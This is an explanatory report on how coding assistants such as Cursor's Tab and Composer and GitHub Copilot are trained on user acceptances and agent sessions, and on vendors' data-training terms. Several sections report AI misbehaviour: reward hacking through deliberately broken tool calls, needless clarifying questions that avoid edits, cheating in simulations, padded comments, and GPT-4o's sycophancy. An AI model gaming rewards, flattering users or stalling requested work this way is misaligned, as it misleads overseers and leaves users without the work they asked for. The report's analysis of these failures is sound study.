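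The same shared weights also have to serve developers who want different things. Some developers told GitHub that its next edit suggestions were too eager, while others wanted them to appear immediately and all the time. A reward with a fixed 25% threshold can't satisfy both groups. GitHub says it is exploring suggestions that adapt to each developer's habits, but the gain from knowing who the user is may be modest. When Mozannar and colleagues gave their acceptance predictor each programmer's identity and trained it on that person's other sessions, its score for telling accepted from rejected suggestions rose only from 0.780 to 0.795, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

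Few outsiders have the users to repeat Cursor's experiment. According to *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of reinforcement learning for programming, research on code completion mostly relies on substitutes for user feedback. Completions are often fragments that can't run on their own, so researchers reward a model for producing something close to the code a programmer originally wrote, or train it on preferences constructed from that code. RLinf's developers modified an editor plugin to report accepts and rejects, but they had too few real users, so they used a language model to score the completions from 0 to 10 instead. Training raised a small model's average score from 4.5 to 6.9, slightly above that of a model from the same series with about twenty times as many weights. This shows that the training procedure can raise scores given by a language model, but it isn't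 evidence about what programmers would accept.

### What Cursor's figures imply

Cursor reported that its new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher accept rate. If the number of requests stayed the same, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01).

The company doesn't give the accept rate itself, so this example assumes it was 25%. Out of 1,000 suggestions from the old model, users would accept 250 and reject 750. The new model would make 790 suggestions, of which users would accept 32%, or about 253, and reject 537. Users would accept almost the same number of suggestions as before and reject 28% fewer.

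A perfect filter could have achieved nearly the same result. If it hid 21% of the old model's suggestions, all of which users would have rejected, the accept rate would rise by about 27% (1 / 0.79 ≈ 1.27). Real filters make mistakes, so the Tab model probably also improved some of the suggestions it still made. But the published figures can't rule out that those suggestions instead became shorter and easier to accept. They also don't show how much of the change came from reinforcement learning, because Cursor doesn't describe what else differed between the two models.

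The table below shows GitHub's figures for next edit suggestions for comparison. Its last column is the product of the two changes, again assuming the number of opportunities to make a suggestion stayed the same.

| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Accepted suggestions (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab, September 2025 | −21% | +28% | +1% |
| Copilot next edit, April 2025 | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
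| Copilot next edit, May 2025 | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| Copilot next edit, November 2025 | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

The May and November releases closely resemble Cursor's result, but GitHub describes a different way of training. It first trained on pull requests, the finished changes that developers submit for review, and got a model that was reluctant to touch unfinished code. Pull requests omit the intermediate steps and contain hardly any cases where the right action is to do nothing. GitHub then recorded editing sessions from volunteers inside the company and trained on those. Later it added reinforcement learning, with a large reasoning model as the grader. It used users' accepts and rejects to compare the finished models. So fewer suggestions and a higher acceptance rate don't show that a vendor has trained on live accept/reject signals.

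### The data from Microsoft employees

GitHub says that training on interaction data has helped. When it announced that it would train on some customers' data from April 2026, it reported that over the previous year it had begun to include interaction data from employees of Microsoft, its parent company, and had seen "meaningful improvements, including increased acceptance rates in multiple languages". The announcement gives no figures and doesn't name the languages or explain what GitHub compared. It also asked customers to share their data, so GitHub had a reason to stress the benefit.

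GitHub's *The road to better completions* gives the most detailed public description of Copilot's completion model. The model was trained on nearly 10 million code repositories, then on filling gaps in code and with reinforcement learning that rewarded quality, relevance and helpfulness. The article mentions feedback from developers, but it doesn't describe live accepts and rejects as a reward. The resulting suggestions had a 12% higher acceptance rate, and 20% more of their characters stayed in users' code. Suggestions also arrived 35% sooner, which may itself have raised acceptance. At JetBrains, about two thirds of completions no longer fit the code by the time they are ready, because the developer has typed something else.

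Interaction data can improve a model without any accept/reject reward. The early Copilot extension that Thakkar examined took a snapshot of the surrounding code 30 seconds after each acceptance or rejection. Thakkar suspected that GitHub trained on these snapshots but couldn't confirm it from the extension's code. Thakkar also found that the extension didn't send snapshots for users who opted out. For the developer who ignores torch.norm and types torch.linalg.norm, the snapshot would contain the replacement. Ordinary next-token training on it would teach the model what to write, which a rejection alone can't do.

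Companies have also been able to use this kind of training for their own code. In a public beta of custom Copilot models, GitHub (2024) let business customers fine-tune a private model on data that could include their developers' prompts and Copilot's suggestions. The benefit would then stay within the company whose developers supplied the data. With the Microsoft data, employees of one company supplied the records, but the model went to Copilot's users in general.

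### What an acceptance measures

Ziegler and colleagues, who work at GitHub, make the best case for acceptance as a measure. They matched 2,047 survey responses from Copilot users to the respondents' usage records. Of the measures they tried, acceptance rate best predicted how productive people felt, better than how much accepted code was still there after 30 seconds to 10 minutes.

However, the correlation was weak (0.24), so differences in acceptance rate accounted for only about 6% of the variation in productivity scores. Both measures also depend on the same person's opinion. Someone who likes Copilot may accept more of its suggestions and give it a better rating, whether or not it saves time.

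Sahoo, Pujar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service*, tracked what users did with suggestions after accepting them. Ansible Lightspeed, a tool from the software company Red Hat, writes instructions for automating computer systems. Its returning users accepted 40,938 of 62,099 suggestions, or 65.9%. They then deleted 18% of the accepted suggestions and rewrote at least half of another 7%. The researchers proposed a stricter acceptance rate, which doesn't count these suggestions as accepted, or any whose most important part the user replaced. That rate was 49.1%.

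A deletion doesn't always mean the suggestion was bad. Sahoo and colleagues think some users may have accepted suggestions just to read them properly, because grey text is hard to review, while others may have been trying out different prompts. Some heavy edits were matters of taste. When users changed the name of the component that a suggestion called, about a fifth of the time they only replaced its full name with a shorter form. Still, a reward based only on pressing Tab would count all accepted suggestions that were later deleted as successes. A vendor could wait ten minutes to check whether the code survives, which would fit easily into Cursor's 1.5-to-2-hour cycle, but a bug found the following week would come too late for that cycle.

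Rejections are ambiguous as well. In earlier work, Mozannar and colleagues asked 21 programmers to review their sessions afterwards and label what they had been doing at each moment, such as thinking or checking a suggestion. A model given only the logs predicted acceptance correctly 62% of the time, compared with 84% for a model also given these labels. Acceptance evidently depends a good deal on what the user is doing. A programmer may also reject a suggestion after taking a useful idea from it.

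Training a model on acceptance can therefore move its suggestions away from what programmers need. Mozannar and colleagues took correct solutions to 164 Python problems, cut each one off at every possible point and used their predictor to estimate which version a user would be most likely to accept. When the prompt already contained at least one line of the solution, the version with the highest predicted acceptance ended within the first fifth of the solution for over 60 problems. For at least 40, it was a single token. The predictor was trained only on Copilot's suggestions, which may already have been short, so the experiment doesn't prove that every reward based on acceptance has this effect.

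GitHub optimized the original Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, but later concluded that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. It began optimizing also for the number of characters that users accept and keep. During reinforcement learning, an early version of the new model then padded its completions with comments. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary comments.

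### When users approve of worse answers

Outside code completion, researchers have tried to train models on the feedback people give in conversation. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, searched two large collections of chatbot conversations for signs of praise and complaint. In one collection, the prompts that led to praise were of lower quality than average. Many came from users who tried to get the model to break its rules and praised it when it complied.

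Liu, Zhang and Choi then trained two small models to favour the kinds of answers that users had praised and avoid those that had drawn complaints. On a set of difficult questions, one model's score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 or 24.3, depending on the collection, while the other model stayed about level with one collection and improved with the other. Some of the noise arose because another language model had to detect the feedback in the text and often got it wrong. Pressing Tab to accept a suggestion is much less ambiguous than a remark in a chat, but even with perfect detection, users would still sometimes reward the wrong behaviour.

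OpenAI had this problem on a much larger scale in April 2025, after it updated GPT-4o, the model it then used in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, so it flattered users, confirmed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so the ratings were probably not the only cause.

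The checks before the release missed the problem partly because they relied on the same kind of approval. In an A/B test, a small number of users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model based on the users' reactions. It finished the rollout on April 25 and began to reverse it three days later. It first changed the system prompt, then went back to an earlier version of the model, which took about a day.

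Users have a better chance of catching a bad answer when it is code, because code may fail to compile or break a test. That doesn't help with torch.norm, which is outdated but still works. A developer who doesn't know it is outdated will probably press Tab. Under Cursor's simplified reward, that acceptance would earn the full 0.75 and make the model slightly more likely to suggest the old function to everyone. Checking whether the code survives for ten minutes wouldn't help either. GitHub has a language model score completions before release, partly on whether they avoid deprecated functions, so the scoring model may catch a mistake that thousands of users have accepted.

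## What happens when models are trained on whole agent sessions

A developer who presses Tab is reacting to one suggestion, usually within seconds. When the developer gives a whole task to a coding agent, the reaction comes later and covers much more. Suppose the developer asks for a function that scales vectors to length one, and the agent takes 40 steps to search the project, open files, write the code and run the tests. At step 9 it copies the outdated function torch.norm from an old file, but everything else is fine. Half an hour later, the developer replies that torch.norm is deprecated. The vendor can turn that reply into a low reward, but the reward applies to the whole session and doesn't identify step 9 as the mistake. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

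In its basic form, the policy gradient method multiplies every step by the same reward:

update from one session = reward × (gradient for step 1 + gradient for step 2 + … + gradient for step 40)

A negative reward therefore makes the 39 useful steps less likely along with the mistake. Cursor trains Composer, its own model for coding agents, in a similar way. According to *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the final reward applies to every token the model writes during a task, including the summaries it writes so it can continue past its context window limit.

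Training still reinforces the useful steps overall because they also appear in many successful sessions, but this takes a lot of data. Suppose users are satisfied with 70% of sessions that don't contain a certain mistake and 60% of those that do. A vendor would need about 180 sessions of each kind for that difference to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out chance. If the mistake lowered satisfaction by only one point, from 70% to 69%, the vendor would need about 17,000 of each.

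For Composer 2.5, Cursor added a way to correct a single step. *Introducing Composer 2.5* gives the example of a model that calls a tool that doesn't exist, gets an error and goes on to make hundreds of other calls. The error barely affects the final reward. Cursor inserts a hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools, and calculates how it changes the model's probabilities. It then trains the model, for that turn only, to produce similar probabilities without the hint. If the hint cut the chance of calling the missing tool from 30% to 2%, the update would move the chance without the hint towards 2%. In effect, this turns in-context learning into a change in the weights. A developer's complaint about torch.norm could serve as such a hint, although Cursor doesn't say that it makes hints from users' messages.

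### A new checkpoint every five hours

In March 2026, Cursor's *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, described how the company trains Composer on live use. The cycle starts with software in the editor recording how users respond to the current checkpoint. Cursor collects billions of tokens from these sessions and converts the responses into rewards, which the training program uses to adjust all the model's weights. Cursor then runs the new checkpoint through its tests, including CursorBench, a set of tasks from its own engineers' sessions. If the tests show no significant regressions, users start to receive the checkpoint through Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model for them.

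The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several checkpoints a day. As with Tab, this speed keeps the data fresh. Jackson and colleagues say the reward is noisy even with fresh data, so training needs large batches. Training on older data would also be more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

This schedule suits short tasks, because users usually respond to Composer's suggested edits within an hour. If an agent worked alone for six hours, the user's response would arrive after Cursor had replaced the checkpoint. Federico Cassano, Composer 2's research lead, says in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that Cursor was shortening the cycle to make training more stable, but would have to lengthen it again for longer tasks. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback on such tasks to be rarer but clearer, because the user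 will judge a finished result.

Cursor reveals little about the reward. Cassano described looking for signs that a user was happy or sad about an output, but declined to say what reward signal the main training uses. Jackson and colleagues add only that part of the live reward comes from the edits the model makes.

### What the A/B test measured

Cursor reports that in A/B testing on Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often, and latency, the time users wait for the model, fell by 10.3%.

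Jackson and colleagues don't give the number of users, the length of the test, the margins of error or the starting rates. They also don't say whether the first two figures are relative changes or percentage points. If one request in ten drew a dissatisfied reply, a relative fall of 3.13% would mean about 97 such replies per 1,000 requests instead of 100. Detecting a change that small takes roughly 72,000 requests for each version, or more if the same users send many of them. Cursor could probably collect that many in days, so chance may not be the main problem with these figures.

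The lack of any measure of correctness is more serious. An edit can stay in a codebase because it is right or because nobody has noticed it is wrong, and a working call to torch.norm could stay there for years. Faster answers alone may also explain why users complained less.

As with filtered code suggestions, the share of edits that persist can rise because the model attempts fewer difficult ones. Cursor doesn't report how many edits each version made in the A/B test, so outsiders can't tell whether this happened. Composer did start avoiding risky edits at one point during live training.

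### Broken tool calls and needless questions

Jackson and colleagues describe two cases of reward hacking by Composer. In one, Cursor originally discarded training examples that contained an invalid tool call, such as a broken request to read a file. Composer then began to produce broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not receive a negative reward.

The model could have learned this behavior without a plan, although Cursor calls it deliberate. The probabilities of all its possible outputs add up to 1, so making some less likely makes others more likely. On hard tasks, valid calls mostly ended in failure, so training made them less likely. Training also penalized other outputs that led to failure, but not the broken calls, because Cursor had discarded those examples. On easy tasks, valid calls earned positive rewards, which kept broken ones rare.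 This would produce the pattern Cursor saw. The company fixed the flaw by keeping the examples and counting the broken calls as negative.

In the other case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because a bad edit could lower its reward and a question, which contained no edit, avoided that penalty. In a simplified version of the reward, a good edit gets 1, a bad edit gets −1 and a question gets 0. An edit with probability p of being good then gets 2p − 1 on average, so asking is better whenever p is below one half. If the user's answer leaves p below one half, asking again is still better.

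Cursor deliberately gave its simplified reward for Tab the same structure. But Tab makes unrequested suggestions, whereas an agent's user has asked for work and eventually wants it done.

Cursor couldn't penalize every question, because it wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. Jackson and colleagues say that a quirk in the reward kept the incentive from ever reversing, so the rate of edits would have dropped steeply without intervention. Cursor noticed the problem while monitoring Composer's behaviour and changed the reward to stabilize the rate. It didn't publish the old or new formula.

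### Practice in simulated sessions

Live training only refines a model that Cursor has already trained in other ways. Cassano told Sequoia Capital that live training can't create a model from scratch, because people won't use a bad model and so won't provide feedback. Cursor built Composer 2 by training Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, first on large amounts of code and then with reinforcement learning in simulated sessions. These sessions run in virtual machines with nearly the same tools that Cursor's users have.

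In a simulation, the model can attempt the same task many times. Suppose it makes 16 attempts, of which 12 succeed and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The training program subtracts the average reward, 0.75, from each attempt's reward, so a success counts as 0.25 and a failure as −0.75. Because all the attempts are at the same task, this cancels out the task's difficulty. Live use provides only one attempt per request, so a low reward may mean either that the model worked badly or that the request was hard.

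A simulation can also check the code with tests instead of relying on a user's opinion. For some of Composer 2.5's training tasks, an agent deleted a feature from a working codebase and the model had to write it again. The tests for that feature determined the reward. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5 as for Composer 2.

Users are harder to simulate than computers. Cursor's engineers have to decide in advance, for example, how much a user minds waiting. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* gives the penalty that they subtract from the reward for effort:

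penalty = [(1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1] / [k(1 − q)]

Here x combines the number of tokens, tool calls and turns, while k and q control the shape of the curve. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, raising x from 3 to 8 adds 2 to the penalty, but on a long task x must rise from 99 to 120 to add the same amount. The penalty therefore pushes the model harder to be brief on easy tasks. Live training can instead use the reactions of people who are waiting.

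Cassano also says the model can sometimes detect an artificial environment and then tries tricks that might earn more reward there. Training on real sessions avoids the mismatch between artificial and real environments, but the signal is weaker because each request gets only one attempt.

The available results suggest that Composer's larger gains came before live training. On CursorBench, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0, Composer 1.5 scored 44.2 and Composer 2 scored 61.3. These scores measure success on set tasks, so they aren't directly comparable with the small changes in the A/B test. But they are consistent with the view of Dmytro Dzhulgakov, who called live training the "cherry on top". His company, Fireworks AI, supplied infrastructure for the training.

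### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but also more likely to be caught. They say a model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas real users need to get their work done. They reason that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must improve the model, and each attempted hack amounts to a bug report for the people who run the training.

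But in both of Cursor's examples, the reward didn't capture what users wanted. Needless questions probably annoyed people, but training continued to reinforce the questions because the annoyance didn't lower the reward enough. Cursor's staff had to notice the change in behaviour and rewrite the reward formula.

While training Composer 2.5, Cursor also used monitoring tools to catch the model cheating in simulations. In one task, the model recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode, the compiled form of a program, to reconstruct a missing interface. Both were ways of getting the answer without working it out. During Composer 2's training, staff also saw the model leave long chains of reasoning in code comments or stop using any tool except the terminal, and they added extra rewards to correct such habits.

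Live use can still provide evidence that a simulation lacks. Users complain, switch to another model or cancel their subscriptions, and a vendor can check whether this happens more often while the measured reward improves. But users may also suffer from the fault. As Dzhulgakov points out, a failed attempt in a simulation only wastes computing time, while in live use it gives a customer a bad experience. Users are unlikely to expose a fault they can't see. If an agent suppresses an error message instead of fixing the bug, its user may be satisfied for weeks.

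### Cursor sessions in the Grok models

A vendor can also pool the records of many sessions and train on them later. Cursor did this for Grok 4.5, which it developed with the AI company SpaceXAI and released in July 2026. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* reports that training included trillions of tokens of Cursor data, covering both existing software and developers' interactions with agents. In the model card, which describes the model's abilities and safeguards, SpaceXAI says that "anonymized Cursor workflow data" was used to improve the model's coding and its work as an agent.

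Neither company explains how it used these records in training. If it used ordinary next-token prediction, the model learned to continue sessions like those in its training data. A record of the torch.norm session would include the original mistake as well as the developer's correction and the agent's repair. According to Cassano, next-token training on code generally has this weakness. It teaches a model to write code but not to tell correct code from incorrect code, so reinforcement learning has to teach that afterwards.

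The published results can't show how much the Cursor data helped, because Cursor doesn't compare Grok 4.5 with a version trained without that data. The model also had an unfair advantage on CursorBench because its training data accidentally included an earlier copy of Cursor's codebase. Cursor says the exact effect is unclear and that it has removed this copy from the data for future models.

The disclosures for Grok 4.6 are less detailed. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) again mentions anonymized Cursor workflow data but gives no amount. SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), as updated for Grok 4.6, lists Cursor data among the additions for the new model, but its section on user data describes only interactions with Grok. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* discusses model-generated examples and engineering data but does not mention records from Cursor's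 users.

The newest data in Grok 4.6's supplemental training was from June 2026, and the model came out on August 12. Any Cursor session in that data therefore took about six weeks or more to affect a released model, compared with about five hours in Composer's live training. SpaceXAI also says the model is "continuously refined on new data", but doesn't say which data it uses or how often it updates the weights.

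Grok 4.7 was released in September. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) and Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* both describe a larger base model and a longer period of reinforcement learning, weighted towards problems that take many hours. Neither announcement mentions Cursor data, but this is only weak evidence that the companies didn't train the model on it, since Cursor's announcement of Grok 4.6 also omitted data that appeared in the model card. Cursor's announcements of the three Grok models also don't specify whether they go through a live training cycle like Composer's.

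### One model for everyone

Composer's live updates and the pooled Grok data both change weights that many users share. One session has little influence on those weights, as a rough estimate shows. Suppose an update uses two billion tokens and an average session has 353,000, which Lulla and colleagues measured for small changes by a different agent. The update would then use about 5,700 sessions. If only one of them contains the complaint about torch.norm, other sessions in which users accepted the function could easily outweigh it.

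To isolate one session's effect on the model, even Cursor would have to repeat the update without that session and compare the two checkpoints. The difference would probably be too small to notice in use.

In return, the developer benefits from everyone else's sessions. Developers with common preferences benefit most. As with GitHub's next edit suggestions, shared weights can't suit users who want opposite things. The people who use the agent most will probably have the most influence on it.

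Separate weights for each organization could avoid such conflicts. In March 2026 Jackson and colleagues said they were exploring ways to tailor Composer to specific organizations or types of work. They argued that live training suits this because it can use sessions from a particular group of people. GitHub had already tried private completion models in its 2024 beta for business customers.

By the same estimate, a company with 500 developers who each made 20 small changes a day with an agent would produce two billion tokens in less than a day. One developer working at that pace would need more than a year to produce enough for a single update. Training separate weights for each developer would therefore require a method that learns from far less data. Training on a single company's sessions could also reinforce that company's bad habits. If most of its developers still accept the outdated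 torch.norm, its private model would learn to suggest it.

Some companies train models for their own products. Dzhulgakov told Sequoia Capital that Fireworks helps many customers with reinforcement learning and that more application companies should follow Cursor's example. Each model is tailored to one product, as Composer is to Cursor, but the product's users share the same weights. Neither Dzhulgakov nor Cassano described a model trained for an individual developer.

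In October 2026 Cursor offered teams another way to tailor their agents. *Introducing the Agent SDK*, by Lalkaka, presents a framework for defining agents in code and connecting them to the places where a team works. A team could use it to build an agent that reviews every proposed change and flags torch.norm, and could have it running the same day without changing the model's weights.

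## What vendors' terms allow them to train on

A vendor can train on a developer's sessions only if it keeps records of them, and its terms set out which records it may use. Suppose the developer who corrected the outdated PyTorch function torch.norm was working in a private repository, which only its owner and invited colleagues can open. The record of that session contains the old code, the correction, the agent's edits and parts of several other files. Whether the vendor may train on it depends on the product, the plan, the developer's settings and sometimes whether the developer pressed a feedback button.

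Vendors' terms show only what the companies allow themselves to do. GitHub may train on sessions from many individual accounts, but it doesn't publish which sessions it selects. A breach of the terms would also be hard for users to detect, because they can't inspect the training data.

### Sending, storing, reviewing and training

A developer who asks whether an assistant "uses" private code may mean any of four things, the first of which is whether the code is sent to a vendor. A hosted model needs the relevant text to answer, so no privacy setting prevents this. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, Claude Code runs on the developer's machine but sends all prompts and model outputs over the network. Cursor requests go through Cursor's servers, which build the final prompt, even when users supply their own API key for a model. To keep code away from vendors, a developer has to run a model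 locally. Brethof AI's *GitHub Copilot in VS Code review* describes connecting Copilot's chat and agents to a local model without a GitHub account, although inline suggestions still need GitHub.

The vendor may also store what it receives, for example to let the user resume a session or to look for abuse. Some business customers have a zero data retention agreement, under which the vendor doesn't keep prompts and outputs after answering. Anthropic offers one for Claude Code only on its Enterprise plan and enables it separately for each organization. According to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information*, when Anthropic released the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it began keeping their users' data for 30 days for safety work, despite having zero data retention agreements with several enterprise customers. Claude Code also saves unencrypted transcripts on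 the developer's own disk for 30 days by default.

Staff may read some of the stored records. Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* allows the company or a model provider to keep and investigate prompts that trigger an abuse detector, even if the user has turned on Privacy Mode, the setting that opts out of training. Claude Code sometimes asks whether Anthropic may look at the session transcript. If the developer agrees, the product removes the passwords and keys it recognizes and uploads the rest, including source code. A person may then read the transcript, which Anthropic keeps for up to six months but says it can't use to train models.

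Training requires the vendor to receive and store the code, but nobody at the company needs to read it. A promise not to train therefore does not limit how long the vendor keeps the code or who may look at it.

### Current terms for three assistants

The table compares the main terms for GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and Cursor. The dates show when the terms took effect for GitHub Copilot and Claude Code. For Cursor, they show when ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, last captured the main wording in its *Cursor Data Use & Privacy Overview*.

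| Product and plan | Date | May the vendor train on sessions? | Data covered | Retention | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Free, Pro, Pro+ | April 24, 2026 | Yes, unless the user opts out | Prompts, suggestions, nearby code, comments, file names, navigation, ratings | Chat on github.com: life of the account, under a change planned for late September 2026 or after | Enterprise-owned repositories are exempt |
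| Copilot Business, Enterprise | April 24, 2026 | No | None | Set by contract; the chat change also applies | None listed |
| Claude Code on Free, Pro, Max | August 28, 2025 | Yes, if the training setting is on | Whole chats and coding sessions | 5 years with the setting on, 30 days with it off | Submitted feedback and safety-flagged conversations |
| Claude Code on Team, Enterprise, API | Unchanged in August 2025 | No | None | 30 days, or zero retention for some Enterprise customers | Submitted feedback; a program that customers can join |
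| Cursor, Privacy Mode off | September 9, 2026 | Yes | Codebase data, prompts, editor actions, code snippets | No period given | None listed |
| Cursor, Privacy Mode on | September 9, 2026 | No | None | Zero-retention agreements with model providers | Storage of prompts flagged for abuse; some models without zero retention |

GitHub changed its storage of Copilot chats, which it previously kept for 28 days (GitHub, 2026). The change concerns storage, so it doesn't by itself give GitHub more permission to train.

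The terms in the Claude Code row for individual plans date from Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025). Existing users had until October 8, 2025 to accept the new terms and decide whether Anthropic could train on their chats and coding sessions. After that date, they had to decide before they could keep using Claude. Anthropic presented this as giving users a choice. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, described it as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because Anthropic could previously train on this data only if users turned the setting on, and could now train on it unless they turned the setting off. Both descriptions are fair, since Anthropic asked everyone to decide but also reversed what its terms allow by default.

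The new terms covered only new or resumed sessions. The data that Anthropic may use includes the entire related conversation, so a developer who reopened a session from the previous month to add one question could bring the earlier messages under the new terms too.

Feedback is the exception that developers are most likely to trigger by accident. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, if a user clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it. This applies even to commercial customers whose sessions Anthropic otherwise promises not to train on. Claude Code's /feedback command also sends the full conversation, including code. The prompt to rate how Claude is doing records only the rating, though developers may mistake it for the same kind of feedback.

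Anthropic may also train its Safeguards team's models on conversations that its systems flag for safety review, regardless of the user's training setting. Those models are meant to detect misuse, so this exception has little to do with whether Claude learns to write better code.

*How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (James, 2026) lists OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini among the assistants that collect conversations to improve their responses and let users opt out. A chatbot's setting may not cover the same company's coding agent, so users of Codex or Google's coding tools need to check the terms for their own product and plan.

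Some vendors, by contrast, do not train on customer data by default. Zed, which makes a code editor, promises in its contract that neither it nor its AI providers will do so unless the customer explicitly opts in.

### GitHub's change of April 2026

On March 25, 2026, GitHub announced that it would train on interaction data from individual Copilot plans from April 24 unless users opted out. The change covered Free, Pro and Pro+, and Brethof AI reports that the default also applies to the newer Max plan. Students and teachers with free Pro accounts are exempt, according to heise's *Only with opt-out*. Users who had already opted out of an earlier form of data collection stayed opted out.

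The announcement excludes private repositories "at rest", meaning code that sits in the repository while Copilot isn't processing it. When the developer asks Copilot to replace torch.norm, the product sends the function and some surrounding code to a model. This text counts as interaction data, so GitHub may train on it unless the developer has opted out, even though the repository is private. Files that Copilot never received remain excluded.

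The boundary was easier to understand when Copilot only completed code, because the model received text from around the cursor. When a developer gives an agent a task, the agent searches the project and opens files, often ones the developer didn't choose. After enough tasks, it may have read most of a small project.

The opt-out applies to the user's account. heise reports that users criticized this in GitHub's discussion thread because they couldn't allow training on a hobby project and refuse it for a client's code. If two developers share a private repository and only one opts out, the code that the other shows to Copilot may still count as training data. GitHub makes an exception for repositories that belong to an enterprise. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* prohibits using personal Copilot plans with university code unless the user has disabled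 training and obtained written approval.

The Copilot opt-out also doesn't cover public repositories. GitHub's terms of service include a separate licence to train on content that users post, which the opt-out doesn't affect. The terms don't restrict other companies' lawful access to public code either. If the developer publishes the repaired project, both GitHub and its competitors may be able to train on it.

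#### The argument over the default

GitHub's main reason for the change was that models learn things from real use that they don't learn from public code or hand-made samples. It cited the gains it had reported from Microsoft employees' data and expected more varied data to help with more kinds of work. It also said its approach matched industry practice and, according to heise, named Microsoft, Anthropic and JetBrains as companies with similar terms. People who opt out keep all of Copilot's features.

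In *Opt out is not consent* (2026), the investor Brad Feld argued that a company should ask before taking someone's work to train a commercial product. Feld found it hypocritical that business customers were exempt while individuals who paid for Pro or Pro+ had to find a switch to opt out. Feld wrote that the notification email didn't link directly to that switch, and that GitHub relied on this because most people would refuse if asked. Feld called the change a reversal, since GitHub had trained on Copilot users' data in the product's early days and then stopped. Feld thought other companies' opt-outs only showed how far the problem had spread.

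Many users agreed. HotHardware's *GitHub Reverses Course And Will Train AI On Your Copilot Data* counted 172 downvotes and 66 mostly negative comments on GitHub's discussion thread. These numbers are a poor estimate of what Copilot users in general thought, because people who are content with a new policy rarely go to a forum to say so. One practical suggestion in the thread, which Feld also made, was to offer a discount or something else of value to people who share their data.

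GitHub's evidence is stronger for training on interaction data than for doing so unless users opt out. The reported gains came from data from its parent company's employees, so they don't show that GitHub needed data from everyone who hadn't objected. An opt-in program might have been enough, though volunteers might be a small and unusual group, and a model trained on their sessions could serve other users less well. GitHub hasn't published a comparison that would show whether opt-in data is enough.

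Users who refuse lose no features, so the dispute is largely about people who don't know they can refuse. The two defaults might have led to similar results if most users had read the announcement and found the setting easily. Feld suspects they would lead to very different results, which would mean that many of the people whose data is used for training hadn't really made a decision. GitHub could test this by publishing how many users opted out and how many opened the settings page.

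### Which company's models can learn

Copilot users can choose models from other companies, so GitHub may not be able to train the model that makes a mistake. Suppose the developer selects a Claude model in Copilot, the model writes torch.norm, and the developer corrects it. GitHub and its affiliates, including Microsoft, may train on that exchange, but GitHub's terms don't allow them to share it with outside model providers for those providers' own training. The correction could therefore improve a GitHub or Microsoft model without affecting Claude.

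If the same developer corrects the same Claude model in Claude Code, using a personal Pro account with the training setting on, Anthropic may train on the session, and GitHub isn't involved. If the developer signs in with a company's API key instead, Anthropic doesn't train on the session by default. Whether Anthropic trains on a company's code can therefore differ between colleagues, depending on their accounts and settings.

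GitHub's promise has some limits. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* lets affiliates use shared data to develop AI, though a user's opt-out also applies to them. ITPro's *Four things you need to know about GitHub's AI model training policy* adds that GitHub may hire service providers to help with training. They would handle the data on GitHub's behalf, unlike a model company using it for its own products.

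With Privacy Mode off, Cursor may share prompts and limited usage data with the provider of a model that the user explicitly selects. A footnote on Cursor's page used to exempt accounts created before October 15, 2025. ConductAtlas compared the June and July 2026 versions of the page and found the footnote missing from the newer one. This alone doesn't establish whether older accounts lost their exemption or whether Cursor also changed the sharing that the footnote referred to, but it gives long-standing users a reason to check the current page.

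Some companies that run models for Cursor, including Fireworks, may also temporarily store inputs and outputs when Privacy Mode is off. Cursor says these companies use the data to make the models run more efficiently and then delete it.

### Cursor after the sale to SpaceX

SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on August 14, 2026, and users wondered whether SpaceXAI, the part of SpaceX that develops the Grok models, would now get their code. It already had some users' code, since Grok 4.5, released in July, was trained partly on Cursor data. Cursor says the acquisition process began in April with a partnership to speed up model training. Onyx Digital's *Four months before the deal closed, the data was already moving* emphasizes this order of events and asks the companies which categories of data they used.

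In its statement on the completed sale, Cursor promises more computing power and cheaper models but doesn't mention data terms. The main wording about Privacy Mode was unchanged in the version that ConductAtlas captured on September 9. Cursor still promised not to train on customer data with the mode on, and reserved the right to "train our models" with it off.

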